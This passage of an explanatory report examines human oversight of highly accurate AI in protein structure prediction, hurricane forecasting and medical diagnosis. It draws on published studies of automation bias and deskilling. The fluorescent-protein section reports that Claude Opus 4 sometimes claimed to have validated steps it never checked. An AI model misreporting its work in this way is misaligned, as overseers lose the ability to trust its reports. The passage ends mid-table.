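Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* offers more than 260 million predictions. People can look up one protein at a time, but programs can also download the predictions in bulk. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) describes an even larger open collection from another system, ESMFold2.

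A biologist can study the PAE chart of a single protein, but someone with a million proteins has to write a rule, such as "keep every protein with an average pLDDT above 80". The invented protein above would pass, with an average of 83.8, although the predicted shape of its linker is meaningless and the arrangement of its domains is unknown. AlphaFold's output included both warnings, but the rule discards them. In 2022, Wong, Krishnan and colleagues also calculated an average pLDDT for each protein in *Benchmarking AlphaFold‐enabled molecular docking predictions for antibiotic discovery*, but they didn't have to rely on it because they had tested the 12 proteins in the laboratory.

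Developers also use predicted structures to train new models. Jumper and colleagues had an early version of AlphaFold 2 predict the structures of about 350,000 sequences. They kept the most confident predictions and trained the network again from scratch on a mixture of these and real structures. A confident mistake could pass this filter, and the next model could learn it. Even so, the retrained network was considerably more accurate when tested against experimental structures. This is good evidence that the method works on average, though an average can hide a rare shared mistake, as it did with KataGo.

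Such a comparison is less reliable if the model was trained on the structures used to test it. *Predicting the structural impact of human alternative splicing* (2025) found that AlphaFold 2's predictions matched a small set of experimental structures well, but noted that the model had probably been trained on them. CASP avoids this problem by testing models on unreleased structures.

### When one model filters another's output

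Protein designers work in the opposite direction, looking for a sequence that will fold into a shape they want. In a typical pipeline, one model proposes thousands of sequences and a second predicts how each will fold. Software keeps those predicted with high confidence to fold into the right shape, and a laboratory makes the best few. The people who choose those few never see most of the rejected designs.

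Whether the second model is an independent check depends on when it makes mistakes. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 designs would work, and that a filter passes 80% of the good designs and 5% of the bad ones. That leaves 80 good designs and 495 bad ones, so about 14% of the survivors work. The designers then add another filter, which would pass the same percentages on its own.

| Behaviour of the added filter | Good designs left | Bad designs left | Share that work |
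|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Its mistakes are unrelated to the first filter's | 64 | 25 | 72% |
| It passes half of the bad designs that the first one passed | 64 | 248 | 21% |
| It passes exactly the designs that the first one passed | 80 | 495 | 14% |

The two filters would agree most often in the last row, where the second adds nothing. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence unless designers know how often the models are wrong together, which they can learn only from experiments. Like Go engines, structure predictors may well share weaknesses, since most were trained on the same public archive of experimental structures, and some were also trained on one another's predictions.

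Still, a model's confidence can be a useful guide. Abramson and colleagues found that AlphaFold 3's antibody predictions kept improving as they generated more candidates, from up to 1,000 random starting points, and used the model's confidence score to choose the best one. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (毛 and 杨, 2026) reports that a Chinese team took first place in several categories at the 2026 CASP contest in Rome with software that runs several prediction engines and chooses among their structures. The team also came first in estimating how accurate a structure is. General AI agents are much worse at choosing among their own predictions. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) found that coding agents with access to databases could predict structures reasonably well, but chose between their attempts barely better than chance.

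All of these tests used sequences that somebody else had picked. A design pipeline searches for sequences that score well, which makes filtering harder. Some sequences will score highly because they are good designs, and others because they happen to exploit a weakness, as the program that beat KataGo did. A bigger search finds more of both. Sarti and Cazals cite experiments in which changing only five residues could drastically alter AlphaFold 2's predicted shape while its confidence often stayed about the same.

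*Structural bioinformatic studies of eight integral transmembrane NADPH oxidases* (2026) used AlphaFold 3 to assess redesigned natural proteins. Most received high confidence scores (pLDDT), but the paper's authors caution that the score derives from training data and may not reflect real biological conditions. The same caution applies to any new protein, because the predictor's past accuracy is a weaker guide to designs that differ more from natural proteins.

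Designers can make the scores more meaningful by comparing them with experimental results. *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality* (Elofsson, Sagadinov and Viliuga, 2026) converts AlphaFold's scores for the surface where proteins meet into the probability that a prediction reaches a stated standard of quality. A 70% probability is easier to act on than an arbitrary score, but it should hold only for proteins like those used to calculate it. A laboratory could keep its own figures up to date by making and testing a few randomly chosen designs that its filter rejected, along with those it accepted. It needs results from the rejected designs to estimate how many good ones the filter discards.

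### When software chooses the next experiment

In an automated laboratory, software chooses an experiment, robots carry it out, and the software uses the result to choose the next one. This is in one way safer than a pipeline of models, because every round includes a real measurement that can show that the prediction was wrong. But it is harder to control than the classic use, because the experiments continue even if the people in charge do nothing.

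*Barrel Shape and Chromophore Rigidity Predict Fluorescent-Protein Photophysics*, an entirely computational study from 2026, shows how people can divide scientific work with an AI. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 wrote all the programs, including those for comparing AlphaFold's predictions with crystal structures of 51 proteins. The researchers chose the scientific questions and methods, reviewed each program before running it, and interpreted the results.

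The researchers had good reason to stay involved, because Claude sometimes reported validating a step when it had run no check, and sometimes stopped at the first error. They made it save its intermediate results and compared these with known structures. People also needed their own knowledge to judge AlphaFold's output. Its average confidence score (pLDDT) for the 51 proteins was 96.7, yet its models lacked the finished chromophore, the part of the protein that glows. A program that filtered by confidence would have accepted them all despite this omission.

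In a laboratory where robots act on such results, a false report of a check could set off a series of useless experiments before anyone looked at the data. If reviewing every experiment is too slow, people can make the important decisions in advance. They can choose the property to improve and how to measure it, limit the materials and the number of experiments, and decide which results should stop the robots. They also have to decide who may use the laboratory, because robots that follow instructions would follow a malicious user's too.

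The choice of measurement deserves the most care. If the robots measure how brightly a protein glows in a test tube, the software will get better at producing proteins that glow in test tubes. Those proteins may not glow in a living cell, and the loop won't test for that unless someone adds the experiment.

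## Hurricane forecasting

Hurricane forecasters learn within days whether they were right, whereas a biologist who doubts a predicted protein shape may need months to test it. Forecasts also can't change a storm's path, so the outcome is an independent test of them. According to scores at the US National Hurricane Center, a Google DeepMind model now predicts storms' tracks better than the Center's own experts do, but those experts still write every official forecast.

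### From guidance to an official forecast

While a storm is active in the Atlantic or the eastern North Pacific, the Center issues a forecast every six hours. Each forecast gives the position of the storm's centre and the storm's maximum wind speed at eight times, from 12 to 120 hours ahead. Forecasters start with the output of many models, which they call guidance. eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) describes the main kinds. Dynamical models solve the equations of physics on supercomputers, statistical models rely on how past storms behaved, and AI models learn more complicated patterns from far more data. Consensus aids combine several models. One of them, HCCA, weights those models by past performance and is designed to correct their biases.

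*Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) describes the forecasting timetable. A cycle that starts at 12:00 UTC ends with a public forecast at 15:00. The American global model doesn't finish its 12:00 run until about 16:00, so software takes the 06:00 run instead and shifts its predicted track to match the storm's actual position at 12:00. The forecaster weighs the adjusted tracks against one another and against satellite and aircraft data, then decides on an official track and wind speeds.

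DeepMind's model, WeatherNext, also starts from the current state of the atmosphere, but it makes its predictions from patterns in decades of global weather and a special collection of extreme storms. It runs quickly enough to produce many scenarios for each storm. Google DeepMind's *How WeatherNext helped the National Hurricane Center better predict Hurricane Melissa* (2026) reports that it produced 50 in 2025 and can now produce 1,000. The Center scores the scenarios' average. The model can't issue a warning, so a person is involved in every official forecast.

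### How the Center scores a forecast

After the season, the Center reconstructs each storm's path and strength and compares every forecast with them. The track error is the distance between the predicted and actual positions, in nautical miles (1.85 km each). Because some storms are harder to predict than others, the Center also runs a simple baseline model that knows how the storm is moving and how past storms behaved, but nothing about the surrounding atmosphere. Skill is the percentage by which a forecast improves on this baseline:

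skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

In 2025, the official 48-hour forecasts for the Atlantic had an average error of 53.4 nautical miles, compared with 190.6 for the baseline. The skill was therefore 100 × (190.6 − 53.4) / 190.6, or 72%. Skill is zero when a forecast only matches the baseline and negative when it does worse.

Forecast error and skill can both rise in the same season. In 2025, the official forecast of Atlantic wind speeds 72 hours ahead was wrong by 15.8 knots on average, compared with 10.9 over the previous five years. But several storms strengthened unusually fast, and the baseline's error rose even more, from 19.2 knots to 31.6, so the Center's skill improved from 43% to 50%.

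The government also sets accuracy targets for the Center. The 2025 target for 48-hour Atlantic track forecasts was an error of 52 nautical miles, and Cangialosi and colleagues report that the Center narrowly missed it.

### A model that beats its users

The Center issued 240 Atlantic forecasts in 2025. Its average track error ranged from 20 nautical miles at 12 hours to 162 at 120 hours, and was below the five-year average at every lead time. The official forecast beat nearly every model, but DeepMind's model was slightly better from 12 to 72 hours. The table gives average track errors in nautical miles for cases where all the main models were available, so the official figures differ a little from those above.

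| Hours ahead | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, DeepMind | Eastern Pacific, official | Eastern Pacific, DeepMind |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 12 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 18.0 | 18.3 |
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

The Center's word "slightly" fits some measures better than others. For Atlantic tracks at 72 hours, DeepMind's skill was only five percentage points higher than the official forecast's (77% against 72%), but its error was 18% smaller. The five-day figures are less reliable because they come from only 59 Atlantic and 49 Pacific forecasts, many of them successive forecasts of the same storm.

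The forecasters could use DeepMind's output, but their track forecasts were still worse than the model's own. People using a model also did worse than the model alone in the lie-detection experiment described earlier. In 2025 this was excusable, because the model was new and nobody could have known in advance that it would be the best.

That excuse is weaker for 2026. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports scores through 6 September from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center. DeepMind's track forecasts were up to 30% better than the official ones five days ahead. The two were about equally accurate on wind speed, and HCCA was the most accurate.

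The Center hasn't published its full-year verification for 2026. It released the one for 2025 at the end of March, so the next is probably months away. The latest scores also come from Franklin, and Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, reports that DeepMind was still ahead on tracks in mid-October.

The mix of storms may explain some of the larger lead. WeatherNation's *2026 Hurricane Season Wrap-Up* (2026) reports that the Atlantic had no hurricane until 7 October, while the eastern Pacific had ten over the season. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) lists only one Atlantic hurricane for the year. The 2026 scores therefore probably depend heavily on the Pacific, where DeepMind already had a large lead in five-day forecasts in 2025.

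DeepMind's model is superhuman at predicting hurricane tracks, at least on average and at most lead times, but not at predicting wind speed. In 2025 its wind speed forecasts were about as good as the official ones in the Atlantic and worse at every lead time in the eastern Pacific.

### Right about the path, wrong about the wind

An AI model can be much worse at predicting a hurricane's wind speed than its track. In 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' AI model predicted tracks about as well as DeepMind's, according to Local 10. Its wind speed forecasts had essentially negative skill, meaning they were less accurate than a simple rule based on past storms.

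*Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's wind speeds were almost 29 knots too low on average. A model with an error of that size would forecast a 100-knot Category 3 hurricane as a 71-knot Category 1 hurricane. When storms strengthened rapidly, the average error was about 70 knots.

The causes were fairly clear. The model divides the world into squares about 28 km across at the equator, which are too large to show the small core where a hurricane's strongest winds blow. Its training also favoured forecasts that smooth out extremes. Both problems affect track forecasts much less, because a storm's path depends mostly on the large-scale winds around it.

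Maier-Gerber and colleagues trained a second system to predict the model's errors, without changing the model itself. They trained it on storms from 2016 to 2024 and tested it on storms from 2025. The correction cut the average bias to about 2 knots and the error during rapid strengthening to about 23 knots, though all the systems they compared still underestimated the peaks of some storms. It applied to the model's single forecast but not yet to its sets of scenarios, which professional forecasters find more useful. During the 2026 season, forecasters therefore still had to be wary of the wind speeds in those scenarios while taking the tracks seriously.

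They could do so because weather agencies score tracks and wind speeds separately. Someone who knew only that the model had an excellent record with hurricanes might have trusted its forecasts of both.

### What the forecasters add

In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett says the answer to whether AI will replace human forecasters is "a resounding 'no'". He also says the official forecast is the most skilful and consistent, "surpassing any individual model forecast". That was false for track forecasts in 2025, according to the National Hurricane Center's own scores. It is closer to the truth for wind speed, and for the years before DeepMind's model was introduced.

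Hogsett's other reasons are that somebody has to work out what each new model is good at, make sense of conflicting output and explain the danger to the public. None of these depends on people drawing the best track. He has since left the Center and founded a forecasting company, HurriLab, whose analysis of Hurricane Isaias ranked DeepMind's model first.

Forecasters can combine models that make different mistakes. Suppose two models have typical errors of 40 and 60 nautical miles. If their errors are unrelated, a simple average of the two has a typical error of √(40² + 60²) / 2, or about 36, which is better than either model. But if the errors tend to go in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.5, the average has a typical error of about 44, and the forecaster would do better to use the first model alone.

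Hogsett expects AI and physics-based models to make different types of error because they work so differently. They aren't completely independent, though. Dan Brown, the Center's head of operations, told AFP that developers trained the AI models on a baseline built with physics-based ones. Blending also becomes riskier as one model becomes more accurate than the rest, because the weaker models add less. This may partly explain why the official track has become less accurate than DeepMind's. A good forecaster could still beat a fixed average by knowing which model to trust in a particular storm, but the track scores suggest that forecasters haven't done this often enough to match DeepMind's accuracy.

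Human forecasters have done better with wind speed. Five days before Hurricane Melissa reached Jamaica in October 2025, it was a weak tropical storm with winds of 40 knots, and the Center predicted that it would become a Category 4 hurricane with winds of 125 knots. Reinhart says in *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges* that the Center then gave nearly three days' notice of a Category 5 landfall. Melissa struck with winds of 160 knots and killed 45 people in Jamaica. The official forecasts of its wind speed were more accurate than any model's up to four days ahead. DeepMind's track forecasts were about as good as the official ones or slightly better.

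Google DeepMind gives a more favourable account of its model, which five days ahead gave an 80% chance of a Category 5 landfall in Jamaica. That forecast was bolder than the Center's and closer to what happened. Both accounts can be correct, because the Center scores the average of the model's scenarios over the storm's whole life, and that average can be too weak even when most of the scenarios correctly show an extremely strong storm at landfall. The forecasters also had good reason to take the model seriously by then, because Melissa came late in the season and they had spent months checking the model's earlier predictions.

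Forecasters do some work that a comparison with models doesn't measure. In September 2025, two neighbouring storms, Humberto and Imelda, threatened to affect each other's paths, and the models disagreed about where Imelda would go. To collect more data for the models, the Center had a research aircraft fly around both storms on the same flight, which nobody had tried before. If the data improved the models' forecasts, that didn't make the forecasters look any better by comparison. Brown also points out that an algorithm doesn't look at live aircraft and satellite data to work out a storm's current structure.

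The Center also has to turn the forecast track into watches, issued about 48 hours before dangerous winds or flooding from the sea are expected, and warnings, issued about 36 hours before. Isaias, which hit Florida in October 2026, shows how issuing these alerts can differ from copying the best guess. Three days ahead, DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours and came closest to the right place. The main physics-based models placed landfall too far west and timed it at least a day late.

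On the morning of 7 October, the Center moved its track east, though it still lay west of DeepMind's and HCCA's. EconoTimes' *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East* (2026) reports that the forecasters also issued coastal watches because the models on the eastern side showed a faster, stronger storm. They did this before their own track had moved as far east as those models' tracks. This was sensible, since people can stand down if a storm turns out to be slower, but can't recover a lost day of preparation. Michael Brennan, the Center's director, told Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, that the Center's blend of models also predicted Isaias's strength better than DeepMind did.

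### Whether steadiness is worth the lost accuracy

Brennan says people also provide continuity. A model may move its track a long way east and then back west six hours later. Forecasters prefer to wait for signs that a shift is real, and they usually adjust the official track gradually. Local 10 says the Center knowingly gives up some accuracy for this continuity.

Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to the Hawaiian islands of Kauaʻi and Niʻihau in September 2026, is the best example. DeepMind's track forecasts had a much smaller average error than the official ones, but they jumped around before settling on a path further east, while the Center moved its track steadily east. Franklin thought the official forecast had still "homed in" on the right track sooner, with steadier timing.

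An invented example shows how the less accurate forecast can be more useful. A town evacuates whenever the forecast landfall is within 50 miles, and cancels if the forecast moves further away. The storm eventually hits the town.

| Forecast | Model's error (miles) | Town's response | Official error (miles) | Town's response |
|---:|---:|---|---:|---|
| 1 | 60 | Wait | 70 | Wait |
| 2 | 30 | Evacuate | 55 | Wait |
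| 3 | 55 | Cancel | 45 | Evacuate |
| 4 | 20 | Evacuate | 30 | Continue |
| 5 | 10 | Continue | 15 | Continue |
| Average | 35 | | 43 | |

The model's average error is 19% smaller than the official forecast's, but the town that follows the model evacuates people, sends them home and then has to move them again. The town that follows the official forecast gives one evacuation order and keeps to it, but gives it six hours after the model's first alarm. A town that acted on that alarm and refused to cancel would have gained those six hours but risked evacuating for nothing.

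Steadiness is valuable, but it doesn't have to come from a forecaster. Officials can set a rule against cancelling too quickly, and software can average a model's last few runs to remove some of the jumps. It would be fairer to compare the official forecast with a smoothed version of DeepMind's model than with the raw one.

A steady forecast can also be a sign that forecasters are reacting too slowly. If a forecast already uses all the available information, only new information should change it, and that is as likely to move the track east as west. A long series of shifts in one direction therefore suggests that the forecaster adjusted too little each time, while repeated swings back and forth suggest that the model's adjustments were too large. By this standard, both forecasts of Lowell had faults, although one storm isn't enough to show that these faults are typical.

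The accuracy forecasters lose by not following DeepMind's model closely also varies with the lead time. In the Atlantic in 2025, the model's advantage was only 7 or 8 nautical miles at 36 and 48 hours, about when the Center issues warnings and watches. The Center's forecast cone, which it sizes to contain two-thirds of its past errors, extends 49 and 62 nautical miles either side of the track at those times. Giving up 7 or 8 miles of accuracy to avoid reversing an evacuation seems reasonable. Five days ahead, the model's advantage in 2026 has been much larger, and fewer people have yet taken steps that are expensive to reverse. The case for holding back is weaker at that range, so forecasters should probably follow the model more closely than they do now.

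Steadiness may not be the main reason for the gap. From 2023 to 2025, the official Atlantic forecasts for four and five days ahead were both steadier and more accurate than those of HCCA and the leading American, European and British models. Cangialosi and colleagues didn't include DeepMind's model in that comparison, but it still suggests that steadiness alone needn't make forecasts much less accurate. Forecasters may lose more accuracy by giving weight to weaker models.

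### If forecasters copied the model

The official track is sometimes close to DeepMind's. During Tropical Storm Iselle in August 2026, the National Hurricane Center described one of its tracks as very close to both HCCA and the average of DeepMind's scenarios, and it placed another between the two. The forecasters might have reached the same answer from the other evidence, so the closeness doesn't show that they had stopped using their own judgment.

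Copying the model's track every time would probably have made the official track more accurate in both 2025 and 2026, as expected from the earlier break-even rule. The Center would have to accept the jumps or smooth them. It would have less reason to copy the model's wind speeds, because its own forecasters have at least matched the model there.

The danger would come with an unusual storm that the model got badly wrong. Meteorologists don't know why the model gets a forecast right or wrong, as Michael Lowry told Meszaros, so they can't check its reasoning. They can notice when it disagrees with physics-based models or aircraft measurements, but that takes practice at weighing the evidence, which they would lose if they only passed on the model's answer. It also takes other models for comparison, and paying for the supercomputers that run them would be harder to justify if the official forecast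 were always DeepMind's.

The Center could still score forecasts, because they don't affect the storm's path. In some other fields, acting on a prediction can change the outcome or prevent people from learning what would have happened otherwise. Here the Center would soon see if the model's average error began to rise. It would be less likely to learn about a rare failure in time, since a season has few storms and the Center can score a forecast only after people have used it. As with the Go engines, a good average can hide a serious weakness, although in forecasting no opponent is searching for it.

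If forecasters always copied the model, however, their scores would be identical to the model's, and the Center could not tell whether their own judgment would have improved the forecast or made it worse. To find out, the Center could have forecasters record their own track before they see DeepMind's, at least for some forecasts, and score both. This would also help preserve their skills.

People outside the Center can already use the model's predictions without going through the Center's forecasters. Google DeepMind publishes them on its public website, Weather Lab, and uses the technology for weather forecasts in Google Search. It tells users to rely on their national weather service for official forecasts and warnings, which only national authorities issue. But a family deciding whether to evacuate can look at the raw tracks, including their jumps, before a forecaster has assessed them.

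## Medical diagnosis and screening

Unlike hurricane forecasters, doctors may wait years to find out whether they were right. If a radiologist misses a small cancer on a breast scan, the mistake may go unnoticed until the patient falls ill. Doctors who use AI therefore have to catch most of its mistakes while reviewing the case, and several experiments have tested whether they can.

Much medical AI does one narrow task, such as marking possible growths on the video of a bowel examination or scoring breast X-rays for signs of cancer. These programs are superhuman in speed, but most trials measure how well doctors do with their help, not whether the programs are more accurate than the best specialists. Broader systems now beat doctors by a wide margin on some diagnostic puzzles. In most of the studies below, a doctor makes the final decision and can reject the software's answer, so nominal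 control is secure, but effective control is much less secure.

### An assistant that gradually failed

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. An AI system gave an answer for each recording. The researchers told participants that the system had been 96% accurate in testing, but deliberately made it worse as the study went on. Its accuracy was about 90% on the first ten recordings, 60% on the next ten, 50% on the third ten and zero on the last ten. For the last ten, the researchers also showed each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

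The participants' average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned that the system had got worse. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed.

When there are only two possible answers and the system is always wrong, a score of 58% means that participants rejected its advice more often than they followed it. But half of them had first recorded an answer without help, and these unaided answers didn't become significantly less accurate. From the second block onwards, participants did worse with the system than people did without it.

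They also did worse than the system while it was working well. In the first block, the system made one error, while participants averaged nearly 1.9. At most one of those could have come from following the system's error, so participants must have rejected at least 9.5% of its correct answers. If they caught 58% of its errors, as they did in the last block, they rejected about 16% of its correct answers. By the earlier break-even rule, their review would then improve accuracy only if the system was wrong more than about 21% of the time. Even if they had caught every error, the system would have had to be wrong more than 17% of the time, far above the 4% error rate they had been told to expect.

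Schlicker and colleagues found that committing to an answer before seeing the system's made no difference overall to how well people resisted bad advice, though they had expected it to help. In the last block, participants who committed first did worse, scoring 52% against 65% for those who saw the system's answer first.

A possible reason is that participants lost confidence in themselves sooner than they lost trust in the system. This was reasonable, given what they had been told. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time and believes the system is right 96% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, the doctor would expect the system to be right and themselves wrong in 0.96 × 0.2 = 19.2% of cases, and the opposite in 0.04 × 0.8 = 3.2%. The doctor should therefore give way in six out of seven disagreements. If the system's accuracy has fallen to 50%, the doctor should give way in only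 one out of five. A doctor who doesn't know about the fall can reason correctly from the old figure and still follow the system when it is wrong.

The experiment was small, and nearly half the participants had no professional experience, although experience made no difference to the results. The participants had no patient to examine and little other information. A real fault would probably be subtler than a drop to zero, and a busy doctor would have less time to notice it.

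### Bad advice and missing warnings

An older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, reviewed by Sánchez (2026) in *Augmentation or erosion?*, found an even stronger effect. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on a standard scale. They saw a suggested rating for each one and thought it came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made the suggestions up. The first ten were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

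| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. These figures don't show how often radiologists make such errors in a clinic, because the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of software in clinical use, and the radiologists knew that carelessness would not harm a patient.

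Software can also mislead doctors by failing to mark a cancer. In a study that Sánchez describes, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. A doctor can check a false alarm by looking closely at the marked area, but to find a cancer that the AI missed, the doctor has to keep searching the whole image without relying on the software.

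In another experiment, the same wrong advice harmed doctors' diagnoses about as much when researchers attributed it to a human expert instead of an AI, so some of this problem is not specific to AI. Asking a colleague to review the AI's answer may therefore be a weak safeguard if the colleague sees that answer first. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) found that physicians also struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions, which makes it hard for them to correct their view of the AI as they use it.

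### Faults that one doctor can't see

Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone independently tested it. Researchers who checked its record in 38,455 hospital stays found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Sánchez points out that doctors see alerts one patient at a time, so they can't easily judge the system's overall accuracy.

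A system can also be accurate at the wrong task. A commercial algorithm for choosing patients who needed extra care used their predicted medical costs as a measure of illness. Hospitals spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm selected too few Black patients. In a simulation, using a direct measure of illness raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. A doctor could hardly have discovered this problem by reviewing one patient's score, however carefully.

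### Whether endoscopists lost their skill

In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera and removes any adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark possible growths on the live video. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. Sánchez cites a randomised trial of 685 patients in which the software raised this rate from 40.4% to 54.8%.

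*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how well endoscopists performed without AI once they were used to having it. Four Polish centres introduced AI in late 2021, then switched it on or off according to the date. The adenoma detection rate in unaided examinations fell from 28.4% of 795 in the three months before the introduction to 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

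This would be a large loss of skill in three months, but the study didn't randomly assign endoscopists to work with or without the software, so something else may have changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The endoscopists may have hurried more in the second period, and the researchers had no data on how long they spent looking. The patients also differed slightly between the periods, but the fall remained after adjusting for age and sex.

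Some of the fall may also have been a return to normal after an unusually good period. Among the endoscopists, the five women's detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men's rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could easily be chance. By the published counts, the five women account for about two-thirds of the shortfall in detections. Budzyń and colleagues also found the largest falls at the two centres with the highest initial rates.

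The results with the software switched on are harder to explain by lost skill alone. Endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of those examinations, compared with 28.4% before they had the software, although the difference could be due to chance. More hurried examinations or different patients would lower the rate both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that getting used to AI may also make unaided examinations worse, which would cause trials comparing aided and unaided examinations to exaggerate how much the software helps.

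In a letter published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that endoscopists may have shifted their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel. They thought this would be unsafe only if hospitals failed to preserve the skills needed when the software is missing or wrong. Three researchers from the original study replied that it was meant to generate hypotheses, and that better trials should now test whether the effect is real.

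### What happened when the software was removed

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a US survey in which 77% of physicians were worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. The colonoscopy studies published since the Polish one are more reassuring.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations. Each worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of examinations in which the endoscopists found a growth at least 5 mm across.

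| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced group while they were using it. After it was removed, neither group's results differed significantly from those before it was introduced. However, some of the less experienced endoscopists did few examinations in the last phase, and they had also had many months to improve with practice, so a small loss of skill could have gone undetected.

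The two studies measured different things. The Polish endoscopists worked with AI on some days and without it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm may disappear after the software is gone. In that case, the Polish endoscopists may have become less attentive without losing the ability to find growths. This would still be bad for patients examined on days without AI, but it should be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

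Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, also offer evidence against this explanation. Endoscopists at one centre worked in rooms with and without AI over three years, much as those in the Polish study had, and their unaided detection rate didn't decline. But they could have improved for other reasons in that time. Critics also noticed that doctors in the rooms without AI had found more invasive cancers, 31 compared with 16. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the researchers said that most of these cancers were large, so the software was unlikely to have affected whether doctors saw them, and that the patients in the two groups probably differed.

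So far, one study has found that experienced endoscopists got worse, but several later studies haven't. None of these studies followed doctors who had relied on AI throughout their careers. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees taught with AI later did better on measures of quality, but it included only six endoscopists. Bainbridge's worry about operators who no longer practise would apply most strongly to doctors who had never learned to work without the software, and there is still little evidence about them.

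### When the doctor is the weaker partner

Medical experiments have also found that people can make results worse when they work with an AI that outperforms them, as did the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues mentioned earlier (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2024), which covered studies that are old by AI standards. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those who could consult GPT-4, a general language model now well out of date, scored 76%, and those with only the usual reference sources scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

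Today's systems are much stronger. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* that compared its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026).

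These results show that MAI-DxO is better than generalists at solving simulated cases. They don't show whether a physician could oversee it, because the study tested physicians and the system separately. A calculation outside the study suggests that oversight would be hard. If a system is wrong 17% of the time and a reviewer corrects 30% of its errors, the reviewer will still make the results less accurate by overturning more than about 6% of its correct answers. Physicians who solve only 36% of such cases themselves would find it hard to stay below that limit unless they almost always deferred to the system. They could still refuse a dangerous treatment or notice that a patient had given the system false information, but simulated cases are a poor test of either.

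Doctors can also ignore a correct AI diagnosis. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (2026), five cardiologists read 200 heart ultrasounds, half of which showed a severely narrowed aortic valve. The AI gave every severe case a high probability. Without the AI, the cardiologists misdiagnosed 20.6% of the severe cases. With it, they were faster and more consistent, but only slightly more accurate on those cases.

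Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when doctors can easily check its output. An endoscopist can look at a marked spot on the bowel wall, but checking a complete diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. The valve study partly supports this. Reading an ultrasound is a narrow task, but most of the errors involved patients whose valves were badly narrowed even though the pressure difference across them was fairly low. To a cardiologist who checked it against the pressure reading, the AI's answer would have seemed wrong.

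### Breast screening in Sweden

The best evidence that doctors and AI can work well together comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of 105,934 women. Normally, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software gave each one a risk score, and two radiologists read only those with the highest scores, while one radiologist read the rest. Radiologists decided which women to call back for more tests. Sánchez's review includes the results of the completed trial:

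| | With AI | Two radiologists |
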